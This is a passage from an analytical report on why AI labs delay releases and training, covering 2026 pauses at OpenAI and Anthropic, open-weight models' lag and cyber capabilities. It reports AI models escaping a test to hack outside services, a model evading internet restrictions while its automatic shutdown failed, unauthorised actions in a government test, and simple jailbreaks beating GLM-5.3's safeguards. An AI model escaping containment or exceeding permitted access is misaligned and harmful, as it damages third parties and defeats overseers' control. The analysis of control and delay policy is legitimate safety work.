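| ChatGPT (2022) | None; built for release in about 2 weeks | Far ahead | Losing money, with Microsoft's backing | Anthropic held Claude back |
| o1-preview (2024) | About 2 weeks for METR | About 4 months ahead | Losing money | DeepSeek was working on R1 |

Developers did not need to be profitable to delay a release. Of the six delays, only that of Mythos came from a profitable company, and the first Claude delay came from a company with hardly any sales.

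But profit slack also includes reserves, and every one of these developers had large investors or had recently raised money. Z.ai, for example, raised more than HK$4 billion by selling shares to the public in January 2026. None of them was in Cedar's position. These cases therefore show that a lab doesn't have to be profitable to wait, but they leave open whether it needs reserves.

A lead was not strictly necessary either, since Z.ai waited without one, as did OpenAI with gpt-oss and, after the copy appeared, with GPT-2. All three delays involved weights that brought in little or no revenue, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat its main product. No developer on this list held back its main product for months without at least an apparent lead. The four long delays all began when the developer was at the front or could believe it was.

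That pattern fits the weaker claim that a lead makes a long wait more likely, but six cases can't establish it. The short delays differ from the long ones in several ways, including what the developer stood to lose by waiting and the kind of release. A lead doesn't guarantee a long wait, as ChatGPT and o1-preview show. OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in the same autumn that it was holding back GPT-4, with much the same lead.

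### Delays that nobody hears about

These cases are public because someone chose to disclose them. The first Claude delay became widely known mainly because Amodei talked about it, and the delay supports his argument that Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals. Other labs may have waited a few weeks for a safety fix without telling anyone.

A struggling lab has a particular reason to keep a delay quiet, because the news could put off investors. If poor labs hide their delays and rich ones advertise them, the public record will make money look more important than it is. The table could also understate the importance of money, because it would leave out a small company that waited, ran out of money and closed, and that failure would be evidence that reserves matter.

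Rushed safety tests are even harder to count. Outsiders know about several at OpenAI because employees and testers talked to newspapers, which cover OpenAI far more than they cover small developers.

### Other reasons to wait

Labs often have several reasons for a delay and emphasise the most flattering one. OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but did not release it to the public until December. Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said it still had to improve the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and find more computing power. Outsiders can't tell how much of the ten-month delay was due to safety.

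A shortage of computing power may also have contributed to the delay of Mythos Preview. Partners paid $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 cost 60% less, which suggests that it was cheaper to run. Even so, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when there was enough capacity. If Anthropic could not have served Mythos Preview to the general public in April, it gave up less revenue by waiting than Amodei's account suggests.

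Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity with GPT-2, and Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". But a company that wanted only publicity would not need to double its safeguards staff or sell a model whose filters annoy paying customers.

Anthropic also had legal and political reasons for caution. It was discussing Mythos with American officials before Glasswing began, and the June export controls proved that the government was prepared to stop a release. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the safety decisions Amodei lists as costly, including the Mythos delay, did cost the company a lot. But he thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, though he doesn't specify which. If the Mythos delay was one of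 those, a lab with less money and no lead might have waited just as long.

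## The slowdowns of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the time they bought

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or postponed training, a bigger step than holding back finished models. Delaying training endangers a lab's technical lead more than its sales.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

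OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for customers while staff secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because OpenAI first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

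Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the pause could delay Astra's release. Any delay was short. By 11 September, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial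 testing, but would train a fresh version of the model involved. Work restarted on 1 October. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Anthropic's pause and its November measures

Anthropic had also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It did so after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Roon, a popular AI commentator, welcomed the pauses at both companies but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time, before anything went wrong.

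On 30 November, Amodei announced three measures that no incident had forced on Anthropic:

- Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It would wait longer if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.
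- As an experiment, it would not use any model that advanced the frontier for research on improving future models' capabilities until 14 days after training it.

Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The pretraining delay is hard to verify because outsiders can't see Anthropic's original training schedule. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that a fake delay would probably bring out a whistleblower. Anthropic would also be giving up a lot if it moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work just to disguise a normal schedule.

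### Why six weeks of waiting costs less than six weeks of progress

When a lab postpones pretraining, its researchers keep working with the models they already have. They can test new training methods on a small scale and use the best ones when the large run begins. A model started in January should therefore be somewhat better than the same model started in November. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. This is one reason annawang's proposed waiting period would restrict the use of a new model but let training continue.

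The lab does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers. Suppose they would work k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. If they get the new model t days late, their research falls behind by

t × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

days. A six-week delay to a model that speeds up research by 6% costs about 2.4 days. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same delay would cost 14 days. Postponing a model therefore gains more time once AI does most of the research.

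This simple formula leaves out anything that only the large run can provide. If a dangerous ability appears only in models of the next size, a six-week delay could postpone it by nearly six weeks, minus any time the improved methods save.

OpenAI's September pause may have slowed its research more per day than Anthropic's delay did, because it also stopped staff from running the strongest models with tools. For those 11 days, staff had to do that work with weaker models or without AI.

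### Estimates of the time gained

The AI Futures Project simulated Anthropic's measures with its model of AI progress. Lifland reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period has a larger effect because the lab waits again after every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, which makes the next one late too. The simulations measured the delay to two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

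Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The last column shows their results, and the other two show the AI Futures Project's.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
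| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The lower row matters because Amodei wants a law that would make frontier models wait 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that wait.

The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets are wrong. They differ mainly in their end point. Superintelligence comes after the other two milestones, so the waits have more time to add up.

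Lifland calls even the 14-day wait "non-negligible", but Gould and Bostock are more disappointed with the result. They compare it with Amodei's earlier argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait gains about a third of a year. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer, because each day of waiting gains 2.6 days in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. The AI Futures Project has raised the idea of a much stricter rule, quoted by annawang, under which labs could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier.

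Several assumptions make these figures generous to Anthropic's experiment. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Anthropic promises a wait only for models that advance the frontier. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait continues throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has called it an experiment. If a rival as advanced as OpenAI used its own new models immediately, the world could reach the milestones almost on schedule despite Anthropic's wait.

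Even Anthropic's compliance could be hard to check, because the company counts the wait from the end of training, a date it controls. The independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to verify that date. Under annawang's proposal, a lab would instead register a digital fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, and the wait would start on the registration date.

### Is the offer too small?

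The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that he should have said 85. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate when the company could stop altogether.

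Häggström deliberately made this estimate generous by assuming no progress during the waits. If research continues and each generation makes it 50% faster, the formula above gives a total delay of 28 days. The simulations also give well under 84 days for a 14-day wait, which strengthens his criticism.

However, a measure can have benefits beyond the number of days it delays dangerous AI. Anthropic's security engineers get six weeks to protect the next model's weights before those weights exist, even if capabilities overall arrive only 2 or 3 days later. A hundred people can do more than 11 person-years of work in six weeks. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights, the delay could matter far more than it does in the simulations.

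A pause of a few weeks may not be enough. OpenAI spent its August pause securing its research systems, yet in September a model still reached the internet and the automatic shutdown failed. Shortly before this escape, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the labs still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

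Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for Anthropic, which has to decide which models the wait covers, keep them away from capabilities research and still let safety staff study them. A lab that has solved these problems for two weeks should find it easier to comply with a longer wait, though the practice is much less useful if a longer wait never comes.

The measures may also influence other companies and governments. Rivals will find it harder to claim that a leading lab never slows down voluntarily, and legislators can point to a waiting period that a company already uses. Anthropic disclosed its training pause two weeks after OpenAI did that summer, which is some sign of imitation. But both companies had just had serious incidents, so each might have paused without the other's example.

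Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it alone. Häggström's strongest objection is the moral one that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic with an example in which the chance of things going well is about 80% if Anthropic builds the technology and 60% if someone else does. In that case, stopping alone would double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

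The disagreement depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. If every company's AI would probably be fatal, it hardly matters who builds it first, and any delay is a gain. If Anthropic is much safer, giving up its position could do harm. Its staff are poorly placed to judge this, because people at every lab would like to believe theirs is the careful one. RogerDearnaley's example is an argument against stopping, but it doesn't rule out a delay short enough to leave Anthropic in front.

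### Did the labs need slack or a lead?

OpenAI had no profit slack when it paused, so its pauses are further evidence that a lab can wait a couple of weeks without profits. They are weaker evidence of what a lab would do voluntarily, because OpenAI's models had just broken into other companies' systems, and continuing as before could have led to lawsuits, new restrictions and another break-in.

OpenAI wrote that its security work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power of the work it covers, and that cost will continue after the pauses end. For a job that uses $100 million of computing, that is another $20 million. This was a real sacrifice for a company so short of computing power that it was turning away subscribers. The same shortage may have made the pauses cheaper, if OpenAI could use some of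 the idle training chips to serve customers.

A lead of even a few weeks would have been enough for OpenAI to take its 11-day pause in September without losing that lead. The industry usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about 0.4 points in 11 days. In October, GPT-6 Astra was about 3 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model.

Anthropic had no such margin in late November, when its best public model was roughly level with OpenAI's. It postponed pretraining anyway. If the delay had stopped all its progress for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost 1.6 points and probably fallen behind. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay costs 2 or 3 days, the loss is about 0.1 points, far too small for the index to detect. A lab in a tie could accept that. (Anthropic might also have had a private lead that the public scores didn't show.)

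Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and commercially it could still be. Even if Anthropic's research has barely slowed, customers may get the next model six weeks late, and a rival could win them over first. Anthropic can easily afford such a loss, and its share price rose after the announcement.

Labs also lost less ground by waiting because their rivals were slowing down too. RogerDearnaley points out that safety problems had delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was now giving up. When both leaders lose a few weeks, neither gains much on the other, even without an agreement. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, which would have had the same effect by design.

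The pause on general releases could become the most expensive of Anthropic's three measures. It cost little at first because Claude Fable 5.2 was only three weeks old. But the pause has no fixed end, and if the filters take months to improve, Anthropic will be selling an ageing model against newer ones and will need its cash reserves.

Anthropic accepted a 14-day wait but left a 60-day wait to legislators rather than adopt it alone, which is the best evidence that a lead matters. A lab that is level with its rival might make up the two weeks it loses to a 14-day wait in the simulations, but the two months lost to a 60-day wait could decide who automates AI research first. A lab that simply disliked waiting might have made the same choice, though. A better test will come if Anthropic's security isn't ready in January and OpenAI has moved ahead by then, because extending the delay would clearly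 hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

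## Open-weight models that follow within months

OpenAI is the company most likely to overtake Anthropic during a long delay. Developers that publish their models' weights, mostly Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, are behind both. People who say that no lead is comfortable usually have these developers in mind, because they give away models close to the ones the leaders sell. How much that limits a leader depends first on how many months behind these developers are.

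### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model and find the first closed model that was as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day customers could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

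Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Most earlier flagships had been two to six months behind, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95 days) and DeepSeek's R1 (130 days). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a lab that wants to know how long it will have an ability to itself. For customers choosing a model in December, the free option was three months out of date.

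Other evaluators use different tests. Epoch AI has compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of that index built from hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

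| Evaluator | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

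Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tests differ. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer networks for simulated attacks than it has short tasks. Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

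Even two general indexes can give different lags for the same model. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it went on sale in July. Raschka's index puts the lag at just over three months, even though the model's weights came out later, which should have made the lag longer.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Public benchmarks can overestimate them, since a follower that trains with those tests in mind will look closer to the leader than it is.

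Measuring a lead by how long ago a closed model first matched an open model's score can also make the lead look shorter than it is. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. If the leader stopped improving, an open follower gaining the industry's usual 14 points a year would need almost seven months to close that gap. The two figures differ partly because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to match an open model's score may have been well above it, and the leading models have improved further since.

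### Is the lag getting shorter?

AISI had earlier estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months, based on internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The lag had therefore shrunk by two or three months by July 2026.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), each with its own benchmarks, because models eventually get nearly full marks on any one test. At the start of an era, a closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out what it did and close the gap. In each new era, open models have taken about half as long to catch up with the first closed model as they did in the previous era.

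However, three eras allow only two comparisons, and the result depends on which model one counts as the start of each era. The catch-up time also measures how long open models take to match the era's first closed model, and the leader has usually released better ones by then. Epoch AI's averages show no such trend. Its earlier estimate of the general lag was three months, and its later one is four.

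The lag could also grow suddenly if a closed lab makes another big advance. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jumps in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai came close in August.

### What unreleased models change

All these figures compare public models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The Mythos case shows how much difference this can make. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

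Z.ai was about six months behind Anthropic, counting from February, when Anthropic had its first models of that class. The gap was 20 weeks counting from April, when partners got access, and only 11 weeks counting from June, when Fable 5 went on general sale. A release delay therefore makes followers look closer than they are. Someone who knew only the 11-week figure would conclude that Anthropic had much less room to wait than it did.

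Followers also have unreleased models. Z.ai had finished GLM-5.3 by 14 August at the latest, when it announced the model and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. The gap between the two companies' research was therefore a little under six months.

### Price: does a cheap near-equal cut the leader's margin?

Followers could make a leader less able or less willing to delay a release by pushing down prices, causing the leader to lose customers faster, or making the delay pointless. Lower prices would have this effect by reducing the leader's profit slack.

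Open models are cheaper. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. In ordinary use, GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

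On a task that both models always solve, a customer has little reason to pay $9 extra for the leader's model. On harder work, the extra may be worth paying. Suppose the leader's model succeeds 90% of the time and the open one 80%, at the same prices. The leader's model is then worth the extra $9 if a successful result is worth more than about $90 to the customer. If the open model improves to 85%, the result has to be worth more than about $180. Followers would take the routine work first and leave the more valuable work to the leader, but they would take more of the valuable work as the gap closes.

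Usage in 2026 roughly fits this. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The two figures are months apart, though, and cheaper tokens bring in less money. If an open model's tokens are priced at a tenth of a closed lab's, 40 trillion of them earn as much as 4 trillion of the closed lab's.

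High benchmark scores don't guarantee customers. K3.1 Pro got a mixed reaction despite what Lambert called "incredible benchmarks" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), and Lambert wondered whether anyone would adopt it.

The effect on margins is harder to find. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts came to 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. Its operating margin before special charges fell four percentage points that quarter, and the cuts account for about three of them if customers would have bought just as much at the old prices. But OpenAI, Google and Meta also sell cheap models, so the cuts may have had little to do with open weights.

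The leading labs' total sales are evidence against a strong price effect. Anthropic's revenue grew to an annual rate of about $68 billion while open models were improving quickly. It might have grown faster without them, but they didn't stop Anthropic from building up enough cash to pay for a delay. OpenAI's sales flattened in the autumn, but insiders mostly blamed its own GPT-6.2.

A thinner margin also makes a delay cheaper, which the usual argument leaves out. The invented lab with revenue of $4 billion a month lost $0.6 billion in profit by holding back its model for two months at a 50% margin. At 30%, the same delay would cost $0.36 billion. Cheap followers therefore reduce both the money the lab has and the amount it would lose by waiting. Neither change matters much for a company with Anthropic's reserves, but thinner margins could use up Cedar's ten weeks of cash before the delay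 began.

### Position: do customers leave sooner?

Suppose the invented lab's new model would bring in an extra $600 million a month until a free model of equal quality appears. A two-month delay would then cost the lab $1.2 billion in revenue. That is half of the extra revenue the lab could have earned if a follower working independently will finish in four months, but only a sixth if the follower is a year away. With a close follower, the remaining sales are therefore less likely to repay what the model cost to develop.

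If the follower instead learns by copying the released model, its four months start on the day of release. A delay then holds up the follower too, and the lab keeps its four months of sales. Real followers partly copy and partly develop their models independently. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and that requires no access to Mythos. But every competitor could already tell from Anthropic's April announcement that such a model was possible.

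Z.ai has also timed a release to coincide with the suspension of a leading lab's model. On 12 June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers the next day, a Saturday, and published the weights three days later. Weekend releases are unusual, and Lambert (2026) writes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai seemed keen to exploit resentment over Anthropic's "silent safeguards on AI researchers".

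Anthropic's revenue grew in the quarter after Fable 5 returned, so a mass departure of customers seems unlikely. But growth slowed, and the published figures don't show how many customers had moved to GLM-5.2 or why.

Customers who did move to open models may be hard to win back. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that no provider can change or withdraw a model once a customer is running it. A company whose software stopped working when Fable 5 disappeared might value that more than a somewhat better model. But many businesses use open models through a host such as Fireworks, and switching back from a host is about as easy as switching between closed labs.

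The main weakness of the position argument is that closed rivals are usually nearer to the leader than open-weight models are. In October, the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, according to Newsroom America's report on Anthropic's GLM-5.3 warning (2026). The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level. If Anthropic alone had stopped, it would have lost customers to OpenAI and probably Google long before K3.1 Pro's successor caught up.

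Open-weight developers would be a much bigger obstacle to a long joint pause by the American labs than to a short delay by one of them, because during the pause Moonshot and Z.ai would be the nearest competitors still developing models.

### Purpose: what does further delay protect?

A lab that is delaying a release to prevent misuse may see no reason to keep waiting once someone else publishes a similar model with weak safeguards, even if the lab has plenty of money and a secure position. Birch, the rich hypothetical lab without a lead, was in that situation.

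GLM-5.3 is the most important real example so far. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Fable 5. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

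GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak compared with its capabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested them for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and wants stricter rules, so it has reasons to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and AISI had met little resistance from the earlier GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

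Better training would have helped only a little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The two companies can also close the account of anyone who misuses one of these models. Z.ai gave up that option when it published the weights.

After 25 August, Anthropic could no longer keep Mythos's hacking skills away from criminals by withholding a model of that level. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, concludes from the spread of such models that keeping them from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

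Withholding a model that is stronger than the free ones still keeps the extra capability from criminals. GLM-5.3, a free model, failed ten of Irregular's 13 attacks, and Barry puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A free hacking model is also irrelevant when a lab delays a release for other reasons, such as the new model's skill in biology or doubts about whether the lab can control it.

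The time that open-weight models take to catch up limits how long delaying a release can help prevent misuse. If followers need six months to match a model, a four-month delay has its full intended effect, but a seventh month adds almost nothing. Anthropic stayed well within this limit with Mythos, since Fable 5 went on sale 11 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

Fable 5's filters are now harder to justify to customers. When they send a programmer's harmless request to an older, weaker model, the programmer may well ask what Anthropic is preventing if any criminal can download GLM-5.3. Weak safeguards at a follower could therefore push a leader to loosen its own, even if the leader delays its releases just as long.

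### Would the world have been fine?

The purpose argument assumes that withholding Mythos protected many people. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) had doubted this in early October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of unusual harm and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up what was happening anyway.

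Later that month, many critical flaws emerged in widely used software, along with more reports of hacking, and people began to call these events "Black October". By 30 October, Lambert still largely held the original view but was nervous about it, and admitted that "fine" was the wrong word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

It is hard to say how much of this GLM-5.3 caused. The number of disclosed flaws would also rise if defenders were searching harder with the same tools, and finding a flaw is only one step of an attack. If Lambert is roughly right, a delay had less value to begin with, so followers removed less of that value than Anthropic suggests.

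### A head start of known length

Defenders can use a lag if they know roughly how long it is. AISI describes it as preparation time, when those with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before everyone has similar tools. A leading lab can therefore do more good by giving defenders early access to a model than by keeping it to itself.

A lag of four to seven months gives defenders little time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic normally allows 90 days for a repair, so a four-month lag leaves about one month to find the flaw and get the fix onto users' machines. A seven-month lag leaves about four months. Defenders would be wise to plan for a lag near four months, since AISI's measurements of the lag have been falling.

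Publishing a security fix can also show attackers the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could cheaply and reliably derive exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. A published fix may put users in more danger until they install it. So part of the defenders' head start is worth little unless software companies also deliver updates faster.

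### When openness would slow everyone down

In Gan's model of a race between three labs, complete openness would make every lab slow down. Most of this discussion instead assumes that open models could make a leading lab less willing to delay a release.

If all three labs immediately publish all their findings about capabilities, they share the same frontier and reach each new level on the same day. Research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, because its rivals advance just as far, so each lab's chance stays at one third.

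Openness also removes the hazard externality. When labs share a frontier, one lab's research moves everyone forward by a third as much as it would have moved that lab alone. The time the lab saves and the hazard it counts are then both a third of the total, so it weighs one against the other as the whole industry would.

The labs would reach the same outcome as under Gan's common rule, a takeoff of 69 months instead of 18. If the contest ended but the labs kept their separate frontiers, the takeoff would last 55 months.

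The result holds only if every lab publishes everything immediately and does no private research. Contributing to the shared frontier must also have no downside beyond its effect on the pace, and safety knowledge must grow as it would under the common rule. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications.

Actual releases don't meet most of these conditions. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start. With Gan's value for how much arriving early matters, this raises the lab's odds against each rival by 25% and its chance of winning from 33% to about 38.5%, which restores part of the contest.

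Publishing weights is also different from publishing findings, because weights let others run a model and build on it but don't include the failed experiments, the training data or the plans for the next version. In 2026, the labs that publish weights are mainly followers. The leading labs keep their research to themselves, so they still compete with each other.

Partial openness could even make the race more dangerous. Open weights might help a fourth company reach the frontier and do its own private research there. The race would then have another competitor while the prize stayed the same, and in Gan's examples a fourth lab raises the risk of catastrophe.

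### What could lengthen the lag

The American government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and supporters think this works. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks both the best chips and the data it would need for a competitive frontier model.

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives the opposite reading. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's restricted model on some tests of finding software flaws, the kind of result the controls were supposed to prevent. But on broader tests by AISI and CAISI, it only matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than the restricted model. Z.ai might also have reached that level sooner with more chips. The controls may have lengthened the lag without preventing anyone from catching up eventually.

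Even perfect controls would have a limited effect, because American companies publish weights too. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If every Chinese open-weight model had vanished that day, the lag would have grown by 84 days, from about three months to about six. The increase might be larger if American developers have been learning from the Chinese models, or smaller if they hurried to fill the gap in the market.

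Leaders can also make their models harder to copy. Gan's catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much time this gains. Suppose a leader halts with an 8-point lead, and a follower gains 8 points a year from its own research and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. The follower catches up after 7.9 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends this to 9.4 months, and cutting that rate to zero extends it to 12.

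Followers also learn in ways other than distillation, so blocking it would only partly slow them. Z.ai's practice environments for GLM-5.3 would have worked just as well if distillation had been blocked. Blocking it also has drawbacks. Anthropic already filters for attempts to distil Fable 5, and such filters can catch honest researchers. Anthropic's restrictions on AI researchers caused the resentment that Z.ai took advantage of in June. Cloutier and colleagues think that followers will eventually work out every advance and that only the timing is uncertain.

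Governments could instead ask open-weight developers to wait before publishing weights. Z.ai voluntarily waited almost two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying weights. A longer wait would give defenders more time, and the developer's own customers could still use the model online.

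One objection to a longer lag is that it would leave the strongest models in the hands of a few companies. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. A longer lag would also delay safety research that needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. No single government can impose such a wait on everyone. An American law could hold back Ergo but not K3.1 Pro, the better of the two models.

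## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

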